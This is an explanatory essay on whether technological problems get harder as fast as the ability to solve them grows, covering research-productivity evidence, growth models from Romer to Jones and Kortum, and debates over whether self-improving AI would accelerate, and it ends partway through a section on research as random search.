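# Does the difficulty of technological problems grow as fast as the ability to solve them?

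## The question and how to state it precisely

Technologies tend to get harder to improve as they get better, because people usually make the easy improvements first. But better technologies also bring better instruments and more money and people for research. Economists, historians and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how these effects compare, and so about whether progress slows, holds steady or speeds up.

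For about half a century, the number of transistors that manufacturers fit on a computer chip doubled roughly every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2020) estimates that a doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress became more difficult but stayed exponential because the industry kept increasing its research effort.

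The puzzle is why the effort had to rise at all. The blog Nintil gives an example from physics. The particle accelerators at CERN are far more complex than the Curies' laboratory, but the people who build them have computers and materials that the Curies lacked. Nintil's author admits to having no good explanation yet for why the difficulty of projects should grow faster than the capacity of the tools.

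### Effort, productivity and the growth rate

Three quantities recur throughout the debate. The level of technology, written A, is how good a technology is on a stated measure, such as transistors per chip, crop yield, or output per unit of input. Research effort is the people, money and equipment that go into improving it. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers and call the result the "effective number of researchers". As the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, points out, this is no headcount, since the spending also pays for equipment and materials. Research productivity is the growth rate of the technology divided by the research effort behind it. It follows at once that

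growth rate of A = research effort × research productivity.

Suppose 100 researchers raise the yield of a crop by 2 per cent a year. Each accounts for 0.02 percentage points of that growth. A generation later, 400 researchers work on the crop and the yield still rises by 2 per cent a year. Each now accounts for 0.005 points, so research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. At that lower productivity, 100 researchers would raise the yield by half a per cent a year.

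The identity is true by definition, but data can contradict the further assumption, common in models of economic growth, that research productivity stays constant and a fixed number of researchers can therefore deliver the same percentage growth for ever. On his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander pointed out that if the economy grew by about 2 per cent a year in 1930 and the number of researchers has since risen 25-fold, this assumption implies that growth should now be about 50 per cent a year. He concluded that steady growth from exponentially rising inputs should be the null hypothesis. That is a good reason not to be surprised by falling research productivity, but, as he concedes, it does not explain the fall.

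### Ability divided by difficulty

A simple way to hold the two effects together is to write

speed of progress = problem-solving ability ÷ difficulty of the next step.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses an equation of this form in his book *Superintelligence*. As the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* states it, the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals "optimization power" (the effort put into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard it is to make the system smarter). The same form can be used for any technology.

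Now let both quantities depend on the level of technology. Say that ability grows as A^s and difficulty as A^d. If s = 1, doubling the technology doubles the ability to improve it; if s = 2, doubling the technology quadruples that ability. The exponent d works the same way for difficulty. Dividing one by the other gives

dA/dt = kA^p, with p = s − d,

where k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p is the percentage by which progress speeds up when A rises by one per cent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, who writes the exponent as r, sorts the possible histories by its value. With A = 1 at the start and k = 0.1, they run as follows.

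| Growth exponent p | A at time 10 | A at time 20 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | linear |
| ½ | 2.25 | 4 | quadratic |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | exponential |
| 1.5 | 4 | no finite value | faster than exponential |

The top row surprises people because progress doesn't stop when difficulty grows exactly as fast as ability (s = d). The ratio of the two stays the same, so steps of the same size keep arriving at the same intervals. Even when difficulty grows faster than ability, progress slows without ending. With p = −1, for example, A reaches about 1.7 at time 10 and 2.2 at time 20. Progress would halt only if the next step became impossible at some finite level of A, and the formula A^d includes no such limit.

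Exponential growth requires p = 1, hence s = d + 1, which means that ability must outgrow difficulty by a full power of A, not just keep pace with it. This is because a constant percentage of a growing quantity is a growing amount. Growth of 10 per cent a year adds 0.1 when A is 1 and 10 when A is 100. To take a step a hundred times larger in the same time, the ratio of ability to difficulty must be a hundred times higher. If difficulty has also risen a hundredfold by then, ability must have risen ten-thousandfold.

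In the bottom row, A passes every finite level before time 20. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The formula must stop describing the technology before then, and what matters is how far it holds.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used the balanced case against Bostrom, who had worked through an example in which recalcitrance is constant and intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall let recalcitrance rise linearly with intelligence, as optimization power does, and found that the speed of improvement approaches a constant, so growth becomes linear and there is no "intelligence explosion". His claim that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance is not quite fair. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom as saying that constant recalcitrance would cease to hold near the physical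 limits of information processing, "if not sooner", and that his equations are for illustration only. The algebra cannot show which assumption about recalcitrance is right, because it takes s and d as given.

We must also choose what to count as ability. It has two parts, the amount of research effort and the quality of the tools, and A may affect both. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the growth rate of A would still rise if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing hardware, were held fixed. They call such a rise self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs when the growth exponent is above 1. They describe everything below 1 as "fizzling out", although for values between 0 and 1 each year still adds more, in absolute terms, than the year before. With effort held fixed, they put the exponent well below 1 in industries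 from agriculture to semiconductors. Yet chip density grew exponentially. If better chips brought in the money for the extra researchers, then the exponent for the whole loop was about 1, while the exponent for a fixed team was lower. Both exponents describe the same industry, so it is easy to use the wrong one in an argument.

Sunehag (2026) argues in *From Grind to Grasp* that progress can accelerate over calendar time even as comparable advances take more and more work, as long as resources grow faster than the work required. Writing, printing and digital networks all increased the resources a society could apply to a problem. He adds that the answer can depend on whose work one counts. When AI systems take over part of the research, the computation used for each improvement can rise while the human effort falls.

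### Weak, medium and strong versions of the difficulty claim

"Technology keeps getting harder to improve" can mean at least three things, with quite different consequences.

In the weak version, each one per cent improvement takes more effort than the last. Bloom and colleagues measure this, and in their summary for the economics site VoxEU they write of the research effort needed for "a given proportional improvement". Progress can still be exponential if effort grows enough to make up the difference, and chips are the standard example.

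In the medium version, the work required for the next fixed-size step rises in proportion to the ability to do it, so progress is linear (p = 0).

On the strong version, each fixed-size step requires a constant multiple of the effort the previous step required. Difficulty then grows exponentially with A, faster than any power A^d. To see how far this is from the medium version, suppose that ability starts at one unit of effort a year and rises by one unit with each step. If the steps require 1, 2, 3, 4 units and so on, each takes a year. If they require 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on, the fifth takes a little over three years and the tenth takes 51. The steps would keep arriving annually only if ability doubled every year. Critics of accelerating progress have this version in mind when they say that exponential effort yields linear gains.

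*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same alternatives for AI. The input is "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and the paper estimates that it grows about tenfold a year. If returns diminish so much that exponential growth in effective compute yields only linear growth in new capabilities, progress will be slow. If capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they will grow exponentially. According to the paper, either outcome or anything in between is possible, and nobody can give a definitive answer.

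### The choice of scale

Talking about steps assumes a scale for measuring them, and the choice of scale can turn one version of the claim into another.

Chip density doubled every two years from the early 1970s to 2017, or about 22 times. On an index that rises one point per doubling, progress was linear, at half a point a year, but on the raw count of transistors it was exponential, with density rising about four-million-fold. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over those 22 doublings, so each doubling took, on average, about 14 per cent more researchers than the one before. Measured by the index, the history of chips fits the strong version, in which each fixed-size step takes a constant multiple of the researchers needed for the previous one. It doesn't fit when measured by the raw count, because a doubling at the end of the period added about four million times as many transistors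 to a chip as a doubling at the beginning, for 18 times the researchers. The number of researchers needed to add one more transistor therefore fell more than 200,000-fold.

The economist Brad DeLong raised this objection almost as soon as the work of Bloom and colleagues appeared. In *Must-Read* (DeLong 2017), a January note on an early draft that put the increase in researchers at 25-fold, he counted 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, which would make chips about 32 million times denser. He asked, in effect, whether it was surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the old density took 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling. He saw no reason to make exponential models the default just because they are easy to write down. In *Should-Read* (DeLong 2017), published that September, he wrote that innovation is getting harder in a specification that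 sets the level of research against the logarithm of technology, but asked why that should be the benchmark.

A simple example supports his point. If a team of fixed size adds 2.5 points a year to a technology that starts at 100, the growth rate is 2.5 per cent at first and 1.25 per cent by the time the technology reaches 200. Research productivity, as defined above, has halved, even though the team adds as much each year as before. Bloom and colleagues more or less accept this. They call their unit of ideas "just a convenient definition" and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

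Measuring progress in percentages can be defended, at least for chips. According to Alexander, Michael Webb, one of the co-authors, argued at a conference that discoveries naturally have proportional effects. A new material that makes transistors 5 per cent smaller does so whether the chip holds a hundred of them or a million. This argument is persuasive for transistors, but less obviously so for a whole economy. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, finds that total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for, has grown by constant amounts rather than constant percentages. DeLong's objection to the word "harder" is therefore serious, but it does not change the cost estimate, because anyone who wants chip density to keep doubling on schedule still has to pay for more researchers.

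The break-even point between ability and difficulty also depends on the scale. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, measures AI capability by the logarithm of the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. He compares the boost that AI gives to further research with the rate at which further research gets harder. If the two balance and we ignore the delays in his model, his index rises linearly, which means the underlying efficiency rises exponentially. So if A is the raw measure, "difficulty keeps pace with ability" means that the raw measure grows linearly. If A is its logarithm, the same phrase means that the raw measure grows exponentially, at a rate that differs from the linear case by a full power of that measure.

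Nobody knows which scale is the natural one for general intelligence, and the choice is unclear even in chess. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent, and on that measure the same programs have improved exponentially. He finds one property that is the same on both scales. A quantity goes to infinity within a finite time if and only if its logarithm does. This need not hold when one of the scales has a maximum. For example, a machine's average time between failures may go to infinity on a particular day just because its success rate on those tasks reached 100 per cent.

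## Arguments that obstacles accumulate, and the replies to them

Several philosophers, scientists and engineers have tried to work out from general considerations how fast difficulty rises compared with ability, mostly to rebut predictions that machines will soon improve themselves faster and faster.

### Exponential effort for steady returns

The physicist Max Planck remarked that every advance in science makes the next task harder. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher built a quantitative thesis on this remark in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He assumed that scientists find new phenomena by reaching conditions that nobody has reached before, such as higher energies, lower temperatures or finer resolution. Once they have exhausted one level, they must move to the next, which he assumed takes a multiple of the effort. He concluded that the number of first-rate discoveries rises only with the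 logarithm of the total effort. If the first batch takes 10 units of effort, the running total must reach 100 for the second batch and 1,000 for the third. A society that raises its research effort exponentially then gets discoveries at a steady rate. If it holds its effort at 10 units a year, the batches arrive in years 1, 10 and 100. Rescher therefore expected science to slow, though not to end.

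This is the strong version of the difficulty claim, and its weakness is the premise about cost. Physicists need higher energies for each generation of experiments, but engineers also learn to produce a given energy more cheaply. The net cost of the next level depends on both, and Rescher takes the outcome for granted. The label "first-rate" also raises the problem of scale again. Someone who reserves it for results far above everything else of their time will find a similar number in each generation, even if total knowledge is growing exponentially. Rescher himself held that routine findings grow roughly in step with effort.

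The AI researcher François Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, made a similar claim and tried to derive it from a model. He observed that the number of scientists and their computing power had grown exponentially, but physics had advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. His explanation was that the first people in a field get the results that are both important and easy, so each major discovery multiplies the effort required for the next.

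In his simulation, a field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact between 0 and 100 and requiring a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the greatest total impact. Over 100 runs, the average total impact was 801 for the first researcher, 310 for the second and 246 for the third.

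These figures don't fit the exponential decline that Chollet saw in them. If each researcher had achieved a constant fraction of what the previous one did, the third would have scored about 120, not 246. The running totals (801, 1,111 and 1,357) stay close to the ratio 1 : √2 : √3, and a short calculation shows why. If the impact of problems and the effort they require are both uniformly distributed, and researchers start with the problems that offer the most impact per unit of effort, total impact rises with the square root of total effort until they have achieved two-thirds of all the impact in the field.

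Progress slows much less if total impact grows as the square root of effort than if it grows as the logarithm. Under the square-root rule, doubling the total impact always takes four times the effort, so the effort needed for a fixed-size step rises only in proportion to what the field already knows. If the ability to do research also grows in proportion to knowledge, difficulty and ability grow at the same rate, which is the medium version of the difficulty claim. Under the same rule, an exponentially growing workforce would make exponential progress until few discoveries were left.

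Chollet then put the exponential decline into a model of an AI that improves itself. In the model, each discovery has a constant fraction of the impact of the one before, so the total impact cannot pass a fixed ceiling and the rate of progress falls towards zero. The ceiling comes entirely from assuming exponential decline. Under the square-root rule that his own simulation produces, the AI would improve at a steady rate for as long as discoveries remained. Chollet said he had no data and invited others to gather some. He later added a note pointing to a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as the missing evidence.

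### The complexity brake and the next paradigm

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (MIT Technology Review, October 2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves called the accumulation of obstacles the "complexity brake". The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that the "singularity", the point at which machines improve too fast for people to follow, would come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) reconstructs their argument as follows. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Programmers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or writing something equivalent from scratch. Brain science and AI research show no sign of exponential acceleration, and the complexity brake slows both, so human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

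Passages collected in *Existential risk from AI* show that Allen and Greaves used "complexity brake" to mean that deeper study of a natural system demands ever more specialised knowledge and ever more complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons. This doesn't establish how much harder the work gets. The weak version of the claim would not support their conclusion, because exponentially better tools could make up for the added difficulty. They need at least the medium version, and AI Impacts judged that they had offered too little support for anyone to assess it. A goal may still be met by a given date even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, so those facts by themselves don't show that it will be missed.

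The NESS (2010), the website of the New England Skeptical Society, had already suggested, against Kurzweil, that for some technologies each 1 per cent improvement might be ten times as difficult as the previous one. Its example was speech recognition, where gains in accuracy had slowed. If computers double in power every year, they need about 3.3 years to make up for a tenfold rise in difficulty. Accuracy then improves by one percentage point every 3.3 years, which is linear progress from exponentially improving tools. Developers of speech recognition made rapid gains again in the following years, after they switched to large neural networks.

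Kurzweil's theory allows for such a switch. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that any single method of improving a technology follows an S-curve, with progress that is slow at first, then fast, then flat as the method exhausts its potential. People then turn to a new method, and the technology as a whole keeps improving exponentially. He counted five methods in the history of computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He calculated that computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

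His mathematical model has two parts. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, W, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. So

dW/dt = cW,

and growth is exponential. Kurzweil then multiplies the right-hand side by spending on computers, which itself grows exponentially, and gets a growth rate that rises exponentially too. (The closed formula he prints for this case has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, but his starting equations do give the faster growth that he describes.)

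Kurzweil's equations contain no term for rising difficulty, so a unit of computing power adds as much to knowledge late in the process as at the beginning. If difficulty instead rises in proportion to knowledge, W, then the W on the right-hand side cancels, and spending alone sets the pace at which knowledge grows. Knowledge would grow linearly if spending were constant, but it still grows exponentially in the model because Kurzweil assumes exponential spending. A long record of exponential improvement in computers therefore can't show that the feedback from better computers to better research was strong enough to drive it.

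In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and had apparently not read his 2005 book. He also argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than its wiring looks, because the genome that specifies it contains comparatively little information. This limits how much there is to discover, although a short set of instructions can still be very hard to decipher.

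Scott Aaronson's *The Singularity Is Far* raised a different objection, that what looks like an exponential is usually an S-curve or some other curve. Kurzweil accepts this for each single method, but they disagree about the supply of new methods, which could itself run down. Chollet argued that it does. He treated paradigm changes as another pool of discoveries from which researchers take the best first, and concluded that new paradigms also arrive at only a linear rate. This argument reuses his earlier model and has the same flaw. Nobody knows which paradigms are still to come, and neither side can derive from past ones how many remain or how much effort they will take to find.

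Specialisation, the part of the complexity brake most familiar to researchers, may depend on whether humans or machines do the research. Chollet had pointed out that researchers spend ever longer in training and end up in ever narrower fields. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this happens because human brains can't hold all the knowledge and each new human has to learn it from the beginning. Software can be copied with its knowledge in place. If he is right, part of the difficulty measured in human science would not carry over to research done by machines, though the remaining questions would still be harder.

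### Bottlenecks

Yudkowsky was answering a second essay by Chollet, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), which concerns the system that makes discoveries rather than the supply of them. Chollet argued that intelligence works only as part of a larger system that includes other people, their tools and the economy. When one part improves itself, slower parts become bottlenecks. In science, military empires and personal investments, gains help produce further gains, yet he held that growth in practice is linear or S-shaped. He expected the same of self-improving AI. The argument requires only that one indispensable input fails to grow, whatever the rate at which problems get harder.

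In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky replies that people look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. World output has grown exponentially, so every necessary input must have either kept up or been replaced. This refutes Chollet's more sweeping statement that no complex system in the real world grows by a constant factor. It is weaker evidence against his claim about science, because world output also grew through increases in population, farmland and machinery, and because dollars don't measure understanding. Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress looks linear, which he blames mostly on human bureaucracy.

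Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had to use today's computers, progress would speed up perhaps 50-fold. They would mostly have to run more modest experiments, which finish sooner and use less computing power. He thinks giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed progress up at most fivefold. If both guesses describe steady power laws, a 1 per cent rise in thinking speed raises the pace of research by 0.57 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in computing speed raises it by at most 0.23 per cent. Chollet and Yudkowsky therefore both accept that bottlenecks reduce the gains, but Chollet thinks they remove the acceleration altogether, while Yudkowsky thinks a great deal of it survives.

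Yudkowsky's other evidence is a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum. Yudkowsky infers that human brains combine very inefficiently, so that one somewhat better brain can beat a thousand ordinary ones. One game is weak evidence for a general law, but it suggests another explanation for falling research productivity, which is that some of the decline may come from adding more people to a field.

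The computer scientist Boaz Barak liked parts of Chollet's essay but disagreed about the pace of science. He thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, physicists use computer simulations, and engineers use quantum physics to build new computers. He adds that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. Chollet had granted in 2012 that discoveries supply new tools and better understanding, but denied that these outweigh the growing difficulty. Examples of useful tools can't settle whether they do.

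### Naam's arithmetic

The novelist Ramez Naam tried to calculate what would happen if the work of designing a mind grew with the square of its intelligence. In the first version of his post, quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a new AI 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. In the revised version, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the new AI for the same case is 40 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the next is 19 per cent more intelligent again, and the series tops out at a doubling.

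Both sets of figures follow from one rule with different deadlines. Suppose a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work to build, and a designer of intelligence I does I units of work per unit of time. In one unit of time, an AI at level 2 does 2 units of work, enough to build a mind at level √2, which is about 1.41, or 70 per cent of its own level. But the human team, at level 1, needed four units of time to build the AI at level 2. If the AI also gets four units, it does 8 units of work and builds a mind at level √8, about 2.83, which is 41 per cent above its own. With four units for each design, the next mind reaches 3.36, and the series approaches 4.

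The ceiling is 4 because each generation has four units of time to finish a design. With eight units, it would be 8. Naam's argument produces a ceiling only if each design starts from nothing and designers must finish in a fixed time. The table shows what happens when either assumption is dropped, starting from a human team at level 1.

| Time elapsed | New start each time, four units per generation | New start each time, as long as it takes to double | Earlier work carried over |
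|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 2 | 3 |
| 12 | 3.36 | 4 | 7 |
| 28 | 3.96 | 8 | 15 |
| 60 | 4.00 | 16 | 31 |

When earlier work carries over, the work needed for a small improvement is only the difference between two squares, which rises in proportion to I. The designer's speed also rises in proportion to I, so intelligence keeps growing by half a unit per unit of time. This is the medium version of the difficulty claim. Without a deadline, even designers who start afresh each time make linear progress, at half that speed. Ord calls the time each trip round the feedback loop takes a neglected parameter, and in Naam's example the time chosen determines whether intelligence plateaus or grows endlessly.

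Naam's main conclusion still holds after this correction, because he was arguing against an almost instant takeoff and linear growth is not a takeoff. If earlier work carries over, a cost of I³ would make growth even slower, with intelligence rising only as the square root of time. Exponential growth requires a cost that rises in direct proportion to I. In a follow-up post, which Gwern also quotes, Naam wrote that almost any non-linear difficulty rules out a runaway. That is true of his cost rule in either form, but his claim that improvement would stop depends on the deadline.

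Gwern could not work out what model Naam had in mind, and pointed out that an AI asked to design its successor could at least copy itself. He also objected to the fixed amount of computation, because an AI can acquire more computing power if each doubling of intelligence takes more than the last. This is a good answer to the argument for a plateau, but whether it restores exponential growth depends on how quickly a more intelligent AI can add computers. That speed depends on factories and money as much as on design.

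Naam bases the square in his rule on an analogy with chemistry. He notes that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, but still cannot calculate the behaviour of more than a few electrons exactly. Even the fastest approximations take work that grows with the square of the size of the problem. Gwern replies that theorems about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people seldom need either. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is a standard hard problem, yet by 2007 programmers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05 per cent of the optimum. Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, looked much easier after the program AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures from known ones. These cases show that a steep rise in the work one method requires is a poor guide to the work needed to get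 a result, but they do not show how fast the work of designing minds grows.

Gwern's remaining point is that even a modest gain in intelligence can have large effects. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and each extra neuron presumably added less than the one before, but the difference in what the two species can do is enormous. This is relevant to worries about the effects of machines somewhat more intelligent than people, but it does not change how fast we should expect machines to improve.

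Naam had better evidence in the chip manufacturer Intel, where tens of thousands of people, with perhaps millions of processors, designed better processors and then used those to design the next ones. The time between doublings stayed roughly constant, so this feedback loop did not produce runaway growth. But steady doubling is still exponential growth, which is much faster than the squared cost rule allows. Intel also achieved it by hiring more people as well as by using better chips, and its engineers did not think any faster from one generation of chips to the next.

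### Falling productivity and the intelligence explosion

Most of these critics were attacking an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

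His premises imply that each machine can build a better successor, but they leave open how much better and how soon. If every gain were half the size of the one before, the machines could improve forever without their total gain exceeding twice the first. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis": greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Why AI may not foom* quotes him as calling diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to it.

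The same essay describes each improvement by two numbers, the factor by which it multiplies performance and the intellectual labour it takes. Suppose that each improvement raises performance by 10 per cent, that the machine works faster in the same proportion, and that the first improvement takes a year. If each improvement takes 5 per cent more labour than the last, the intervals shrink, and an infinite series of improvements would take 22 years in total. At 10 per cent more labour, an improvement arrives every year and growth is exponential. At 21 per cent, the intervals lengthen and growth is linear. Each proportional gain takes more work than the last in all three cases, so the weak version of the difficulty claim is compatible with an explosion, steady exponential growth or linear growth.

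*Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives several reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, including bottlenecks and physical limits. A central reason comes from the economics of research. An intelligence explosion requires growth that accelerates over a long period, but research productivity in chips, farming and medicine has fallen steeply as researchers used up the easier ideas. Thorstad argues that AI research will probably follow the same pattern, so self-improvement should fade.

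The conclusion follows if the amount of research effort stays fixed. In Good's scenario it grows, because the machines are the researchers, and better or more numerous machines do more research. In the history of chips, each doubling of density took about 14 per cent more researchers than the last. If AI gets harder to improve at the same rate and AI systems do all the work, the outcome depends on how much each doubling of capability adds to the effective workforce. If it adds 5 per cent, growth slows by about 8 per cent with every doubling, and Thorstad is right. If it adds 14 per cent, growth holds steady. If it doubles the workforce, growth speeds up by about 75 per cent each time, at least until computers or experiments become the bottleneck.

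Thorstad can answer that chip designers had better chips to work with all along and still needed the extra people. That is a fair point about the strength of the feedback while humans did the designing, but it is little evidence of what happens when the product of the research can replace the researchers.

Bostrom's "recalcitrance" is the inverse of research productivity, except that he measures progress in units of intelligence and Bloom and colleagues measure it in percentage growth. When recalcitrance is constant, as in his illustration of exponential growth, each unit of intelligence takes the same effort to add but is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Research productivity in the economists' sense therefore falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Growth stays exponential because the system's own research effort rises as fast as its productivity falls, so evidence of falling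 research productivity counts against his example only if it shows productivity falling faster than effort grows.

None of these arguments establishes how large the exponents are. CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, gave an example on its blog in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, so growth is barely faster than linear. The author concedes that nobody can know for sure whether designing machines is like that. Ord finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, but that some kinds of growth are faster than exponential and never reach infinity. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, a friendly reply to Naam, compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of extraterrestrial civilisations, whose result depends on factors that nobody knows precisely.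 For self-improving AI, two such factors are how much a doubling of capability adds to research, and how much more research the next doubling takes.

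## Growth models in which ideas get harder to find

Economists have worked since the 1990s on how much more research each doubling of technology takes. The model they started from assumed that it takes no more than the last one did. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, treated technology as a count of designs, A, which grows according to

dA/dt = δHA,

where H is the skilled labour that goes into research and δ sets its productivity. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δH, so a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth for ever.

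The A on the right-hand side represents the help that researchers get from earlier work. Romer compared an engineer working today with an equally educated engineer of a century ago. Today's engineer is more productive because other people have since solved a hundred years' worth of design problems. Everyone can use their solutions at once because a design is "nonrival", meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. In another of his examples, a firm spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, and its factory then produces 2 trillion megabytes of storage a year. A second factory with a second workforce would double that. If the firm had also spent twice as many hours on design and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original output.

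Romer assumed that research productivity stays constant and did not claim to have shown it. He called unbounded growth "more like an assumption than a result" and chose the equation partly because it made the algebra easy. He also saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

Between 1950 and 1987, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in the United States rose from under 200,000 to nearly a million. In Romer's model, economic growth should also have risen fivefold, for example from 2 per cent a year to 10, but no such increase occurred. Charles Jones concluded that the model and others like it were inconsistent with the history of the industrialised economies. His paper *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) proposed a modified version in which long-run growth depends on population growth.

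### Jones's equation

In the notation that Ord uses, the central equation of the modified model is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is research effort, and δ again sets the overall productivity of research.

The exponent λ measures the stepping-on-toes effect, the loss from having many people work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles their output if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ = ½. The loss may arise because firms racing for the same patent duplicate each other's work. Jones and Williams included this effect in a growth model and found that a market economy typically still spends too little on research.

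The exponent β measures how fast proportional gains get harder as technology improves, known as the fishing-out effect. It is a net figure, because better tools and knowledge make research easier while the shortage of easy problems makes it harder. With β = 0 and λ = 1, the equation becomes Romer's.

Suppose λ = 1. The effort needed for the next 1 per cent of improvement is then proportional to A^β, and the effort needed for the next unit of improvement is proportional to A^(β−1). When β is between 0 and 1, the first rises as A grows and the second falls. If β = ½ and the technology becomes four times as good, the next 1 per cent takes twice as much effort as before, but the next unit takes half as much. At β = 1, every unit takes the same effort. At β = 3, doubling A means the next 1 per cent takes eight times as much effort and the next unit takes four times as much.

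Jones and Ord agree about the mathematics but use "fishing out" differently, because Jones is thinking of how hard it is to add a unit to A, and Ord of how hard it is to raise A by a given percentage. Jones writes the exponent of A as φ, which equals 1 − β, and speaks of "fishing out" only when φ is negative, that is, when β is above 1. When β is between 0 and 1, he speaks of "standing on shoulders", because past discoveries make the next unit easier. Ord uses "fishing out" for any β above 0.

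### Growing and constant research effort

Dividing Jones's equation by A gives the growth rate:

g = δL^λ / A^β.

For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If research effort grows at rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at βg. Setting them equal gives

g = λn/β.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. If effort grows by 4 per cent a year, λ = 1 and β = 2, technology grows by 2 per cent a year. If λ is only ½, it grows by 1 per cent. In each case, growth tends towards the stated rate. When technology grows faster than that, difficulty rises faster than effort can offset and growth slows, and the reverse happens when it grows more slowly.

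Romer and Jones therefore disagree about what a government can achieve by paying for more research. If an economy growing at 2 per cent a year suddenly doubles its number of researchers, then in Romer's model it grows at 4 per cent from then on, and after a century its technology is 7.4 times as good as it would otherwise have been. In Jones's model, with the numbers above, growth also jumps to 4 per cent, but it falls to about 2.7 per cent after 17 years and 2.1 per cent after 50. Technology ends up about 41 per cent better than it would have been, and the long-run growth rate is unchanged.

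If research effort stays constant, δL^λ is a constant, which we can call c. Multiplying both sides of the equation by βA^(β−1) turns it into

d(A^β)/dt = βc,

so A^β rises by the same amount every year, and A eventually grows as time to the power 1/β. The table starts with A = 1 and growth of 10 per cent a year.

| β | A after 10 years | A after 100 years | A after 1,000 years | Long-run path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
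| 0 (Romer) | 2.7 | 22,000 | 2.7 × 10^43 | exponential |
| ½ | 2.25 | 36 | 2,600 | square of time |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 101 | linear |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 6.7 | cube root of time |

Progress never stops in these cases, but exponential growth is impossible for any β above 0. The percentage growth rate approaches 1/(βt), whatever the initial rate. After 100 years it is 0.9 per cent for β = 1 and 0.3 per cent for β = 3.

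### Research as a random search

Jones's equation allows for rising difficulty but doesn't explain it. Kortum (1997) offered an explanation in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*. He wanted to know why US patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. In his model, research is a series of random draws. Each draw yields a possible production technique of random quality, which is useful only if it is better than the best one so far.

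Breakthroughs become rarer in such a search even if the supply of good techniques never changes. After 1,000 draws, the chance that the next one will set a record is about one in 1,000, and after 100,000 draws it is about one in 100,000. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, compares this to record temperatures, which also become rarer the longer people have kept measurements. These odds hold for any continuous distribution of quality, as long as the distribution stays the same and the draws are independent.

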